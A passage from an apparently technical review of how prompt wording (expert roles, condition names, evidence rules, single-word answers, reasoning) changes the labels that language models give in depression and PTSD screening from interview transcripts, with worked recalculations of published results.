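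The same role had the opposite effect on GPT-3.5 in a second task, where Qi and colleagues asked models to identify cognitive distortions, which are patterns of thinking such as overgeneralising from one failure. The same calculation implies that GPT-3.5 assigned about 36% fewer labels with the psychologist role than without it. GLM-4 assigned about 15% fewer and kept the same sensitivity, so its performance improved. The role evidently doesn't have a consistent effect across tasks on how readily a model assigns labels. These models are now several generations old, so the sizes of the effects may not apply to current ones.

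### Roles that come with other changes

Many prompts add a role together with a symptom list, worked examples or a request for more detail, so the role may have little to do with any change in the labels. In an invented example, a plain prompt flags 40% of people, adding only a role gives 42%, adding only a symptom list gives 55%, and adding both gives 58%. Researchers who ran only the plain prompt and the full one would find a rise of 18 points and might credit "expert prompting", although the role contributes only two or three. They would need all four prompts to separate the effects of the role and the list, and to see whether the role has a different effect when the list is present.

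This problem affects the best-known result for the patient's role. Rosenman, Wolf and Hendler (2024), in *LLM Questionnaire Completion for Automatic Psychiatric Assessment*, had GPT-3.5 fill in questionnaires as if it were the person interviewed in E-DAIC. The sum of its answers predicted PHQ-8 totals with a mean squared error of 24.2 on the test interviews, compared with 33.4 when GPT-3.5 estimated the total directly. The square roots of these figures put the typical error at about 4.9 and 5.8 points. Predictions of PTSD scores also improved.

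However, the impersonation prompt also split the task into separate questions, each in its own session, while the direct prompt asked for one overall estimate. In Lin's data, switching between a sum of symptoms and one overall rating changed a median of 24% of labels, three times as many as the participant role did. A changed label isn't necessarily a better one, but this suggests that the separate questions could account for much of the difference that Rosenman and colleagues found. Asking the same separate questions about "the participant" would have isolated the effect of the role.

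*Mental-LLM* (2023) compared a blank opening with sentences such as "As a psychologist, read the post on social media and answer the question." On six tasks, including stress, depression and suicide risk, the role sentences raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by 0.2 percentage points for GPT-4 and 2.1 for GPT-3.5. But they also identified the text as a social media post. Sentences that gave this context without a role raised balanced accuracy slightly more, by 0.4 and 2.5 points.

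The averages also hide large changes on single tasks. With the psychologist sentence, GPT-3.5 gained 11.6 points at detecting suicidal thoughts in one dataset and lost 9.3 points at detecting suicide risk in another. Balanced accuracy can stay the same even when labels change, because a gain in sensitivity can offset an equal loss in specificity.

Grabb (2023), in *The impact of prompt engineering in large language model performance*, asked ChatGPT how a sad person with a history of depression could be happier. All five replies to the plain question included an empathic statement. Only two of five did when the prompt said "You are an expert psychiatrist" and asked for succinct, specific instructions that mentioned medications and therapies. The request for succinct instructions could easily have caused this drop on its own, without the psychiatrist role.

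Some studies don't allow a comparison between roles. *Menta* (2025), which presents a small model for mental health prediction, tells the model to act as a psychologist in every prompt. *Explainable Depression Detection in Clinical Interviews with Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses a "helpful assistant" to summarise the participant and a "professional psychologist" to write questions based on the PHQ-8. Because the two roles are used for different tasks, comparing their outputs would not isolate the effect of the role.

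### Expert answers and framed conversations

Most studies of expert personas outside screening test whether the personas improve answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a generic expert role, and with more specific roles that software selected for each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

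Giving the model a generic expert role raised its score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy was 4.05 with or without the role. The best method of choosing specific roles raised depth further, to 3.92, and lowered clarity to 4.55. On psychology questions it also raised the overall score, from 4.39 to 4.45, perhaps because many of them asked for advice and the expert roles produced more caveats and structured recommendations.

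One question in Xiao and colleagues' set asks whether months of emotional numbness could be depression, which is close to what a screening tool decides. But the scores can't show whether a role changes who screens positive, because two answers can reach the same conclusion and get different scores for depth, or reach opposite conclusions and both read well. A judge may also give higher scores to text that merely sounds expert. When Abdullahi and colleagues had three clinicians compare answers to patients' questions, the clinicians reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgments about the quality of the reasoning.

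Other recent results are mixed, according to the review in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026). *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compared an expert persona with a randomly chosen one as a control. The expert persona generally did better than the random one in a model trained to follow instructions, but worse in a model trained on written-out reasoning. If a random role changes as many screening labels as "psychiatrist" does, the changes are probably not due to psychiatric expertise.

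*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but that irrelevant details about the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Giving the psychiatrist in a screening prompt a name or a hobby therefore risks worse performance for no obvious benefit.

Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026), in *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, studied how the framing of a person's message affects the reply. They wrote 653 messages about mild or ambiguous distress and produced five reframed versions of each, then gave all six versions to seven small models. The outcome was whether a reply stayed supportive and restrained or read more into the message, up to near-diagnostic conclusions. A statistical model estimated how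 much each framing changed the odds of an interpretive reply compared with the original message:

| Framing | Example of the change | Coefficient (log-odds) | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | "Patient reports general emotional uncertainty" | 1.809 | 6.1 |
| Epistemic | The person is trying to understand the feeling | 1.122 | 3.1 |
| Role | "As someone seeking psychologically informed guidance" | 1.019 | 2.8 |
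| Liability | The person fears effects on relationships or daily functioning | 0.776 | 2.2 |
| Institutional | "In a mental health support setting" | 0.029 | 1.0 |

One sentence in the paper says that the documentation framing had the "lower" rate of interpretive replies and cites a coefficient of 1.81. "Lower" is almost certainly a slip, because a positive coefficient means a higher rate and the rest of the paper describes documentation as having the highest rate.

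The rates also differ between the main text and the appendix. In the main text, documentation framing increased the rate to 0.63 in Gemma-9B and 0.46 in Qwen-0.5B, but in the appendix both rates are 0.96. The main-text numbers may be increases over the original message, since the accompanying figure shows changes, but the appendix rates imply slightly different increases of 0.61 and 0.42. Documentation framing still appears to increase the rate, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

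The methods describe the role framing as giving the assistant a supportive or advisory role, but the printed example describes the person seeking help, so it is not a persona in the sense used here. Some reframings also add clinical information. The liability version includes a fear of effects on daily functioning, which is a reason for greater concern, so a more interpretive reply to it may be appropriate.

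Bedoui and colleagues changed what the person said and measured the style of the reply, so their results can't show whether giving the model a role makes it flag more people or label them less accurately. The documentation result suggests that a summary beginning "Patient reports" might get a higher depression score than the same content in the participant's own words. This is worth testing because some screening systems summarise an interview before rating it.

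## Naming the condition and stating what counts as evidence

Besides choosing a role for the model, whoever writes a screening prompt has to name the condition and decide what counts as evidence for it. These choices change what "yes" means, so if two prompts produce different labels for the same person, both labels may be right.

### Four questions that sound alike

A developer who wants to screen for depression could ask any of these questions:

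| Question | What "yes" means | What would show whether the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person depressed? | The person has the illness now | A diagnosis from a clinical interview |
| Would this person score 10 or more on the PHQ-8? | The person's own answers would reach the cut-off | The completed PHQ-8 |
| Are there clear symptoms of depression? | The transcript contains obvious evidence of symptoms | Clinicians' ratings of the same transcript |
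| Are there signs of a psychiatric disorder? | Some condition seems likely, not necessarily depression | An assessment that covers all the disorders |

A diagnosis and a PHQ-8 screen can give different results for the same person, because a diagnosis of major depression requires low mood or a loss of interest and a positive screen does not. Someone who sleeps badly and feels tired nearly every day, and has trouble with appetite and concentration on more than half the days, scores 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 10, a positive screen, without reporting either. Someone who feels hopeless and takes no pleasure in anything nearly every day, but has no other symptoms, scores only 6, a negative screen despite clear symptoms of depression.

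The time period also matters. The childhood diagnosis of depression in interview 381 might justify a "yes" to the broad question about psychiatric disorders, but it doesn't show that the participant would score at least 10 on the PHQ-8 now.

A study that asks a model one of these questions but scores the answers as if it had asked another will count some correct answers as errors. For example, the prompt printed in *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) asks only for "signs of a psychiatric disorder", but the study scores the answers against separate diagnoses of depression, PTSD and anxiety.

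Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, matched the question to the questionnaire more closely. Their prompt lists the eight PHQ-8 symptoms and asks how often the patient had each one in the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 3. But it adds two words that are not in the PHQ-8, "irritable" in the item on low mood and "schoolwork" in the item on concentration. It also describes the transcript as a conversation between a psychologist and a patient, although Ellie was an animated character talking to research participants.

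On 100 of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, the best model, GPT-4o, gave the same answer as the participant 49% of the time, averaged over the eight items. Teferra and colleagues tried other prompts but don't report the results, so we can't tell from the study whether the closer match helped.

### "Has depression" and "clear symptoms"

Ali and colleagues compared several ways of asking about the same 275 E-DAIC interviews. They wrote three yes/no prompts, which they used for depression and then for PTSD, and two prompts with four possible answers: depressed, PTSD, both or normal.

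| Answers | Prompt | What the model has to decide | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 1 | Whether the interviewee is "exhibiting" the illness; "No" means "no clear symptoms" | Explains why the interviews exist; if unclear, choose the most probable label |
| Yes/no | 2 | Whether the interviewee "exhibits symptoms" and the illness "is indicated" | Focus on language patterns, emotional expressions and demeanor |
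| Yes/no | 3 | Whether the interviewee exhibits "clear symptoms" | Answer as a psychologist |
| Four-way | 1 | Whether the interviewee "has" depression, PTSD or both, or is "Normal" | Explains why the interviews exist |
| Four-way | 2 | Whether the interviewee exhibits "clear symptoms" of depression or PTSD | If unclear, choose the most probable label |

None of the five prompts mentions the past two weeks, the PHQ-8 or the PCL-C, although the team scored the answers against those questionnaires. Some of the instructions are also hard to follow. In yes/no Prompt 1, a person with one or two clear symptoms but no illness fits neither answer. Prompt 2 asks about demeanor, which a transcript barely shows. The printed template for Prompt 2 names depression in its first sentence, though the team also used it for PTSD. If the models received the template unchanged, the PTSD version began by asking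 about depression.

The next table shows the balanced accuracy of the 14 models that read transcripts. For the four-way choice, balanced accuracy is the average share of correct answers across the four groups, so guessing would give 25%. The last row is a simple average calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Depression, prompts 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | PTSD, prompts 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Four-way, prompts 1 / 2 (%) |
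|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.9 / 74.7 / 65.7 | 68.6 / 74.4 / 71.4 | 43.2 / 40.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.9 / 74.1 / 76.3 | 62.1 / 68.8 / 71.1 | 41.3 / 44.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.8 / 67.3 / 63.5 | 73.7 / 66.6 / 69.4 | 29.5 / 37.9 |
| Mistral NeMo | 66.0 / 66.6 / 64.0 | 70.0 / 71.3 / 65.7 | 37.7 / 38.7 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 63.2 / 75.2 / 61.8 | 69.3 / 67.4 / 70.1 | 38.2 / 37.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 73.0 / 67.7 / 75.0 | 64.7 / 73.3 / 65.4 | 26.3 / 35.8 |
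| GPT-4o mini | 75.8 / 72.3 / 74.0 | 76.6 / 77.0 / 70.0 | 39.9 / 45.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8 / 74.8 / 77.5 | 66.5 / 66.1 / 68.0 | 43.3 / 47.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.2 / 75.3 / 75.3 | 71.0 / 73.2 / 67.5 | 41.2 / 45.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 74.3 / 72.7 / 74.0 | 68.8 / 70.5 / 70.0 | 41.2 / 45.4 |
| Gemini 2 Flash Lite | 76.9 / 69.1 / 77.3 | 65.7 / 65.5 / 68.4 | 42.9 / 43.7 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 74.2 / 70.4 / 74.2 | 57.9 / 63.3 / 67.1 | 38.1 / 40.5 |
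| Gemini Flash Thinking | 73.4 / 70.7 / 76.6 | 64.3 / 64.7 / 69.6 | 39.5 / 40.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.8 / 73.0 / 77.3 | 69.4 / 72.9 / 67.5 | 44.2 / 43.4 |
| Average | 72.7 / 71.7 / 72.3 | 67.8 / 69.6 / 68.7 | 39.0 / 41.8 |

The choice of yes/no prompt hardly mattered on average, but it made more difference for individual models. The median gap between a model's best and worst prompt was about 4 points for depression and 6 for PTSD, and the gap for Phi-3.5-MoE on depression was 13. No prompt was best overall. For depression, Prompts 1 and 2 were each best for four models and Prompt 3 for five, with one tie. With 275 interviews, gaps of a few points could easily be due to chance, so these results give little reason to prefer any of the three wordings.

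Ali and colleagues also compare the prompts by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, and report a slight advantage for Prompt 3 on depression. That comparison looks unreliable. With Prompt 3, DeepSeek R1 has a reported balanced accuracy of 77.5% and an F1 of 0.78. But with 86 positives among 275 people, the ordinary F1 can't exceed 0.71 at that balanced accuracy. Some of the published scores must be another kind of F1, probably an average over the positive and negative groups, which tends to be higher.

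Phi-3.5-MoE's scores imply that it flagged more people with Prompt 2 than with Prompt 1. With Prompt 1, its balanced accuracy of 63.2% and F1 of 0.45 imply a sensitivity of about 34% and a specificity of about 93%, so it flagged about 43 people, or 16%. With Prompt 2, its balanced accuracy of 75.2% and F1 of 0.65 imply that it flagged at least 38%. An increase is to be expected, since only Prompt 1 tells the model to answer "No" if there are no *clear* symptoms. But the prompts also differ in other ways, and this is one model out of 14.

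In the four-way task, the "clear symptoms" prompt did better than the "has" prompt for 11 of the 14 models. Much of the average gain came from Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, which scored close to chance with the "has" prompt. Without them, the average gain falls from 2.8 points to 1.8. The "clear symptoms" prompt also listed its rules and included instructions for unclear cases, so the gain may not come from the phrase itself.

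The condition's name also changed when the team added worked examples. In the printed few-shot version of Prompt 1, the question is whether the text seems to come from a person who "has Depression", while the zero-shot question is about "exhibiting" the illness. Any difference in results could therefore come from the examples or from the question's wording. The reported gains from adding examples are also doubtful. The paper reports that examples raised GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy by 6.6 points, to 71.4%, but its zero-shot table lists 75.8% for that model.

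### What "moderate" means

Severity labels need a definition as much as the condition does. For depression, Ali and colleagues asked models to choose among five levels, from minimal to severe, and described the higher levels by their effect on daily life. The PHQ-8 instead scores severity by how many days each symptom was present. Someone who has every symptom nearly every day but still gets to work would be severe on the questionnaire and perhaps only moderate by the prompt's description.

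For PTSD, the team asked each model which PCL-C scores it would call little to no, moderate and high severity. The scale runs from 17 to 85, and the team told the models that a score above 44 suggests PTSD. GPT-4o mini put "moderate" at 45 to 60, and Gemma 2 9B put it at 18 to 43. By GPT-4o mini's ranges, 188 of the 275 participants had little or no PTSD, compared with 95 by Llama 3.1's.

GPT-4o mini had a balanced accuracy of 69.2% on Prompt 1 when scored against its own ranges, and 51.2% when scored against ranges from earlier research. The ranges may not explain the whole 18-point gap. DeepSeek R1 chose exactly the same ranges as the earlier research, yet its two published scores, 57.9% and 52.2%, differ by 5.7 points, so something else must have differed between the two sets of results. But GPT-4o mini's gap is much larger, and a developer who asks for "moderate PTSD" without giving score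 ranges or a clear description leaves much of the definition to the model.

### Symptoms nobody mentioned

Ellie did not ask about each PHQ-8 symptom, so a transcript may contain nothing about appetite or concentration, but the model still has to score those items. One of the wordings that Lin tested tells the model to use only explicit reports, to rate undiscussed symptoms as "Not at all" and not to speculate. Compared with the other four wordings, it lowered the median share flagged by 27 percentage points, and the share fell in ten of the 11 models. In the 86 newer interviews, the reduction was 31 points.

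The 27-point fall and the median of 21% of labels that this rule changed come from different comparisons. The fall compares each model's median share flagged under this wording with its median under the other four. The 21% is a median over matched pairs of configurations, each comparing this wording only with the questionnaire wording. The figures would conflict if they described the same two configurations, because a 27-point fall would then require at least 27% of labels to change.

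Because the rule changes the assessment policy, a careful human rater's label could change too. Suppose an interview covers five of the eight symptoms, leaving out sleep, appetite and concentration, and the rater scores the five 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, for a total of 8. A rater who follows the rule adds three zeros, and the screen is negative. A rater free to infer might reason that someone with these scores probably has some trouble with the other three, add three ones and reach 11, which is positive.

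The strict rule makes sense if a clinician needs to trace every point back to something the patient said. It is flawed if the aim is to predict the questionnaire score, because participants answered all eight items whether or not Ellie raised the subject, and the rule could miss up to 9 points if three symptoms went undiscussed.

The strict rule could still improve the results by accident. Nine of the 11 models in Lin's study typically overestimated PHQ-8 totals, several by 5 points or more, and lowering the scores would offset some of that error. The share of people flagged might then move closer to the true 30% because two errors had partly cancelled out, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the model had become better at reading interviews.

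Lin's wording also combines three instructions, so the 21% can't be attributed to the rule about undiscussed symptoms alone. For example, "I've been living on coffee" suggests tiredness without reporting it. A model told to count only explicit reports might ignore the remark even without a rule about undiscussed symptoms. Testing each instruction separately would show how much each one contributes. Letting the model answer "not discussed" would also help, because a rating of 0 can mean either that the participant denied a symptom or that nobody asked about it.

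The opposite policy, using every cue including tone and avoidance, changed only 8% of labels, and 9% in the newer interviews. This may be partly because the questionnaire wording already allows inference, since it only tells the model to use the interview as its source. Transcripts also contain no tone of voice, and it can be hard to tell from the text whether a participant avoided a subject or Ellie never brought it up.

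### When the model does not know the scale

Naming a questionnaire in the prompt works only if the model has learned its contents. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2026) used OpenAI's o3-mini to rate 409 people at high risk of schizophrenia on the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS), which scores 24 symptoms from 1 to 7. The model could not reliably list the symptoms, so the team put the scale's full instructions in the prompt. Those instructions left out that a score of 1 means the symptom is not present, so the team had to add this for every item.

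Chen and colleagues suggest that studies of depression can usually leave out such definitions because the PHQ-8 is more common in models' training text. They also report that, in early tests, "seemingly innocuous" changes in wording could strongly affect the scores. This is a useful warning, but the article doesn't list those changes or say how far the scores moved.

In their main results, the model's scores were too low when interviews left symptoms out. Some interviews were semi-structured and asked systematically about psychotic symptoms, while others were open conversations. In the English-language semi-structured interviews, the model's average total was 36, compared with 38 from the researchers' assessments. In the open ones, it was 28, about 10 points too low. The lowest possible total is 24, so the model's average was only about 4 points above the minimum when it should have been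 about 14 above. The model underestimated anxiety, depression, guilt, suspiciousness and hallucinations in particular.

Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to patients not mentioning symptoms they were never asked about. Lin's strict rule had a similar effect. The line "1 = not present" may have contributed, since 1 is a natural score for a symptom that never came up, but the team did not test the prompt without that line.

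One of their accuracy measures hides the problem. For each symptom, they calculated how often the model's score was within one point of the researchers' score. The median was 88% for the open interviews and 84% for the semi-structured ones. But any given symptom is absent in many patients, so a model that nearly always answers 1 will usually be within a point. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement between raters, was lower for the open interviews (0.42) than for the semi-structured ones (0.73).

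### English and Chinese prompts

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested whether models give a post the same label after translation, which is meant to change only the wording and not the meaning. They machine-translated English social media posts with known depression labels into Chinese, then checked the translations with GPT-4.1 and a manual sample. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B classified each post as minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression, with instructions in the same language as the post. Xu and Hu ran every post 30 times in each language and used the most common answer.

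Accuracy was similar in the two languages, at 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese for GPT-4o, and 44.7% and 41.7% for Qwen3. But both models underestimated severity more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, and Qwen3 underestimated 46 and 17. GPT-4o also overestimated 38 posts only in English and 19 only in Chinese, which is partly why its accuracy changed so little. The downward shift in Chinese was greatest for moderate and severe posts, where missing someone matters most.

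Xu and Hu suggest that the models may have absorbed different social attitudes to mental illness from Chinese and English text. In support, they report that both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most of the attitude scales. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show that these attitudes caused the lower severity ratings. Machine translation could also have made the posts sound milder. A second translation method gave broadly the same pattern, though the size of the effect varied.

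Because the posts and the instructions changed language together, the study can't show which of them mattered. Chen and colleagues changed only the language of the transcripts, giving o3-mini English instructions throughout. In the semi-structured interviews, the average error was +0.8 points for Spanish, −2.3 for Korean and −1.3 for English, so there was no clear sign that another language lowered the scores. However, the patients differed between languages, and there were only 57 Spanish and 39 Korean transcripts, counting both kinds. Testing English and Chinese instructions on English and Chinese versions of the same interviews would separate the two effects. Neither study did this, and Xu and Hu's posts are much shorter than an interview, so the size of the effect in interview screening is unknown.

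### Whether a depression label is about depression

Even when a prompt names depression, the model might flag anyone who sounds distressed. Lin checked this by comparing how closely each configuration's scores followed depression severity on the PHQ-8 and PTSD severity on the PCL-C. All the prompts named the PHQ-8, but only 4% of configurations produced scores that correlated significantly more strongly with it than with the PCL-C. In the newer interviews, about 1% did.

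This is a weak test because the two questionnaires correlate at 0.84. A configuration that responded only to what the PHQ-8 measures, and correlated with it at 0.5, would still correlate with the PCL-C at 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42. With 189 participants, the test would miss a difference that small about four times in ten. Even so, if most configurations were that selective, more than 4% should have passed.

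A deeper problem is that both questionnaires ask about sleep, concentration and loss of interest. A model that correctly detected insomnia would estimate both scores more accurately, and these data can't show which condition the insomnia was a symptom of.

Lin also looked at participants with a PHQ-8 total below 10. Among those with similar totals, configurations were more likely to flag people with more PTSD symptoms (a partial correlation of 0.36, and 0.23 in the newer interviews) and people who talked more (about 0.25 in both sets of interviews). These are only associations, but they suggest that some false positives for depression are people with a different problem. Trauma symptoms may have led some participants to describe distress that the PHQ-8 doesn't cover.

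Ali and colleagues' four-way task is a more direct test because the model has to choose between the conditions. A model that recognised distress but couldn't tell depression from PTSD might answer "normal" for 80% of people with neither condition and "both" for 80% of people with both, but be wrong about everyone with only one. Its balanced accuracy would be (80 + 80 + 0 + 0)/4 = 40%. The 14 models averaged 39% with one prompt and 42% with the other, so a model could get the typical result without being able to separate the two conditions. DeepSeek R1 reached 47.7%, which may reflect some ability to separate them.

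The published tables don't show how often each model confused one condition with the other. Ali and colleagues asked the same models yes/no questions about depression and PTSD for the same 275 people, so they had the data for a simpler check, comparing each model's two answers for each person. If the two answers matched for nearly everyone, changing the name of the condition would have made little difference. People with only one of the conditions would be the most informative, because a model that can distinguish the two should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

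## Requiring a single-word answer

Many screening prompts end with a rule such as "Answer only yes or no." The rule makes replies easy to process, but it also changes how the model chooses a label.

### What the rule changes

If a model can answer at length when asked whether someone is depressed, it might list some symptoms, mention what the interview left out and conclude that the case is unclear. Requiring a single-word "yes" or "no" rules out that conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with three permitted answers gives "unclear" a probability of 45%, "yes" 30% and "no" 25%. If the prompt no longer permits "unclear" and its probability is split between the other two in proportion to their own, "yes" rises to 55% and the label becomes positive. The split may not be proportional in a real model, so removing "unclear" could also change which of "yes" and "no" is more likely.

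Requiring a single-word answer also stops the model from writing out its reasoning first, so it has to produce the label directly from the prompt. The model does the same when its reply begins "Yes, because", since a reason written after the label can't have influenced it.

Finally, the rule determines which words the model chooses between. A model may be more likely to produce some words than others regardless of the interview's content, so a choice between "yes" and "no" can give a different result from a choice between "depressed" and "normal", or among the four words that Ali and colleagues used.

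Requiring a single word gives researchers replies that a program can read and compare across models. If the model gave a written assessment instead, a person or another model would have to decide whether "some depressive features" counts as positive, which would add a second judgement.

### Refusals and replies in the wrong format

Instructing a model to answer in one word makes other replies less likely but doesn't rule them out. The model may refuse to give a diagnosis, or add a paragraph of advice. A program that labels replies by searching for the word "yes" would mislabel "I can't answer yes or no" as a yes.

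How researchers count replies that give no label can change the results considerably. In a hypothetical sample of 100 people, 30 are positive on the questionnaire. The model refuses to label ten people, perhaps because they mention suicide, and eight of those ten are positive. It labels 18 of the other 22 positive people as positive. Sensitivity is 82% if researchers leave out the refusals and 60% if they count them as negative.

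Lin's method prevents refusals by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers, which can hide how likely the model was to refuse. If a model gives "yes" 3%, "no" 2% and the start of a refusal most of the rest, rescaling the two permitted answers to total 100% raises "yes" to 60%, and the label is positive. Lin therefore also recorded the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, which would be 5% in this example.

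A reply in the wrong format can also be the more sensible one. *Automating PTSD Diagnostics in Clinical Interviews* (Tu, Powers and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 and Llama 2 to give a reason and then an answer to questions about clinicians' interviews with patients. One item required the number of months a patient had had symptoms. The patient said they began at about age 12, but the transcript didn't give a current age. GPT-4 returned no number. Llama 2 answered 108 months, while the clinician had recorded 480. In such cases Llama 2 tended to invent an age and calculate from it. A program that checked only the format would accept Llama 2's answer and reject GPT-4's.

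*LLAMADRS* (Kebe, Girard and colleagues, 2026) had 25 open models estimate depression scores from 541 interviews with psychiatric inpatients, and counted every unusable reply as the largest possible error, 60 points for a total score. The nine standard models produced no unusable replies, but some of the 16 reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before replying, used up their token allowance before giving a score. One of these, QwQ 32B, gave no usable score for an average of 35 interviews per run. Those failures account for almost 4 points of its average error of 21, which makes its judgement look worse than it is.

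### Better judgement or a different cut-off

Researchers often expect a model to judge better if it reasons first. *Dep-LLM* (2026) argues that a single overall judgement of a long interview tends to miss clues scattered through it. In its method, the model extracts what the person said about family, work, mental health and medical history, then combines the four into a summary before judging.

Reasoning might instead mainly move the model's cut-off for giving a positive label. A model that has to justify a positive label may give fewer of them without getting any better at telling who is ill. Sensitivity would then fall and specificity would rise. If the model's judgement had improved, at least one of the two measures should rise without an offsetting fall in the other.

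Zhu and colleagues' 2025 study shows why accuracy alone can't settle whether requiring a single-word answer improves screening. The 553 participants each answered five questions about their daily life and recent good and bad experiences, and clinicians diagnosed them in separate structured interviews. The prompt printed in the paper asks about psychiatric disorders in general, forbids any reasoning, and requires one line, "Prediction: Yes" or "Prediction: No". For depression, Llama 3 8B had a sensitivity of 93.8% and an accuracy of 22.4%. With step-by-step reasoning, its sensitivity fell to 38.8% and its accuracy rose to 62.6%.

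The rise in accuracy does not by itself show a large improvement, because only about 80 of the 553 participants had depression and answering "no" for everyone would have been 86% accurate. The published figures imply that the model flagged 499 people when it answered directly and 189 when it reasoned first. The table compares the number it flagged correctly with the number expected if it had picked as many people at random.

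| Diagnosis | People with it | Direct: correct flags (expected at random) | Reasoning: correct flags (expected at random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 80 | 75 (72) | 31 (27) |
| PTSD | 125 | 120 (113) | 35 (43) |
| Anxiety | 148 | 140 (134) | 47 (51) |

With the direct prompt, the model was barely better than chance. Reasoning moved the cut-off a long way but didn't help the model tell people with a condition from those without it. For depression, balanced accuracy was 52% with the direct prompt and 53% with reasoning.

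The totals of 499 and 189 are the same for all three diagnoses, so the team probably ran the prompt once per interview and scored the same answers three times. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same set of interviews, reports that about 52% of participants had some current disorder. So even for the question in the prompt, the direct version flagged far too many people and the reasoning version too few.

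It isn't clear how the team ran the reasoning condition. The results table lists it, but the paper doesn't print or describe its prompt, and the only prompt it prints rules out reasoning. The team split each transcript into chunks and averaged the model's predictions over them. With the direct prompt, the model flagged about 97% of people when the chunks were shortest and 80% when they were longest. If the reasoning run used a different chunk length, that could explain some of the fall from 499 to 189.

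GPT-4.1 Mini made the opposite error on the same interviews, finding only 28.4% of the people with depression, although its accuracy was 86.5%. It may not have received the same prompt as Llama. Its results imply about 40 flags for depression and 27 for PTSD. This difference suggests that its prompts named the condition, and the paper mentions prompts tailored to each disorder. In the 2026 study, the prompt named the disorder and asked for two or three sentences of explanation before the label, and GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy for both conditions was almost identical to its accuracy in the 2025 paper. Either the format made little difference to this model, or both papers report the same run. The gap between Llama and GPT-4.1 Mini in the 2025 paper therefore can't be attributed to the model alone.

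### What the written reasons contain

The 2026 study also suggests why reasoning might make a model stricter. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues counted certain kinds of words in GPT-4.1 Mini's explanations. Explanations that mentioned coping, support from others or normal functioning more often led to a "no", and those that mentioned impaired functioning more often led to a "yes". For anxiety and PTSD, the explanations for missed cases contained more symptom words than those for correctly flagged cases. The team concludes that the model often noticed symptoms but discounted them because the person seemed to be coping.

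The symptom count is weak evidence for that claim, though it may be right. In the team's example of a "no" explanation, the model writes that there are no clear reports of "persistent low mood, anhedonia, hopelessness". All three are on the team's list of symptom terms, so a simple keyword count would record three symptoms even though the model wrote that none was clearly reported. Some of the extra symptom words in missed cases could come from lists like this one. The team also acknowledges that the explanations may not reflect what produced the label. Asking for a direct answer on the same interviews would show whether writing the explanation makes the model more likely to answer "no".

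### A short rationale for PTSD

In *Detecting PTSD in Clinical Interviews*, Chen, Ben-Zeev and colleagues (2025) compared direct answers with reasoned ones using Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than Llama 3 8B. They gave it the participant's side of the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews, 56 of which were with people who were positive for PTSD on the PCL-C. Every prompt described the model as an experienced psychiatrist and listed the PTSD symptom criteria from DSM-5, the standard American diagnostic manual. The direct prompt asked for a 0 or a 1 "without any additional explanation". Another version added two example transcripts, one from a person with PTSD and one from a person without it. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning in under 100 words.

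| Prompt | Sensitivity | Precision | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 78.6% | 56.4% | 76.5% | 0.841 |
| Direct, with two examples | 92.7% | 47.7% | 76.6% | 0.883 |
| Short rationale | Not given | Not given | 72.2% | 0.705 |

Adding the two examples lowered the model's cut-off for a positive label. The direct prompt flagged about 78 people and the version with examples about 107, with almost no change in balanced accuracy. (The paper's text gives the balanced accuracy with examples as 75.0%, which fits the sensitivity and precision better than 76.6%.) When the team required a probability of at least 98.5% for a positive label instead of 50%, F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.71. They chose that threshold using the questionnaire results, so it might work less well on new interviews.

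The rationale prompt seems to have been stricter than the direct one. It was correct for 97% of the PTSD-negative people with the lowest PCL-C scores, compared with 89% for the direct prompt. However, it missed 7% of the most severe PTSD cases, while the direct prompt caught them all. The four-point drop in balanced accuracy could be due to chance, since there were only 56 positive cases.

The much larger drop in AUC could partly come from how the team measured it, rather than from reasoning harming the model's judgement. They had the model write its reasoning, fed that text back and read off the probabilities of 0 and 1. After a rationale that favours PTSD, the probability of 0 would probably be low, so most scores may end up near 0% or 100%. If a score has only two values, its AUC equals its balanced accuracy, because ties count as half. The AUC of 0.705 is close to the balanced accuracy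 of 72.2%, so the probabilities seem to have added little to the label. A fairer test would collect, say, 20 rationales per person and rank people by how many ended in a 1.

The paper's methods section describes reasoning before the classification, but the printed prompt puts the "Final Classification" at the start. If the model followed the printed prompt, it gave the labels in the last row before reasoning, and only the AUC measures the model's performance when it reasons first.

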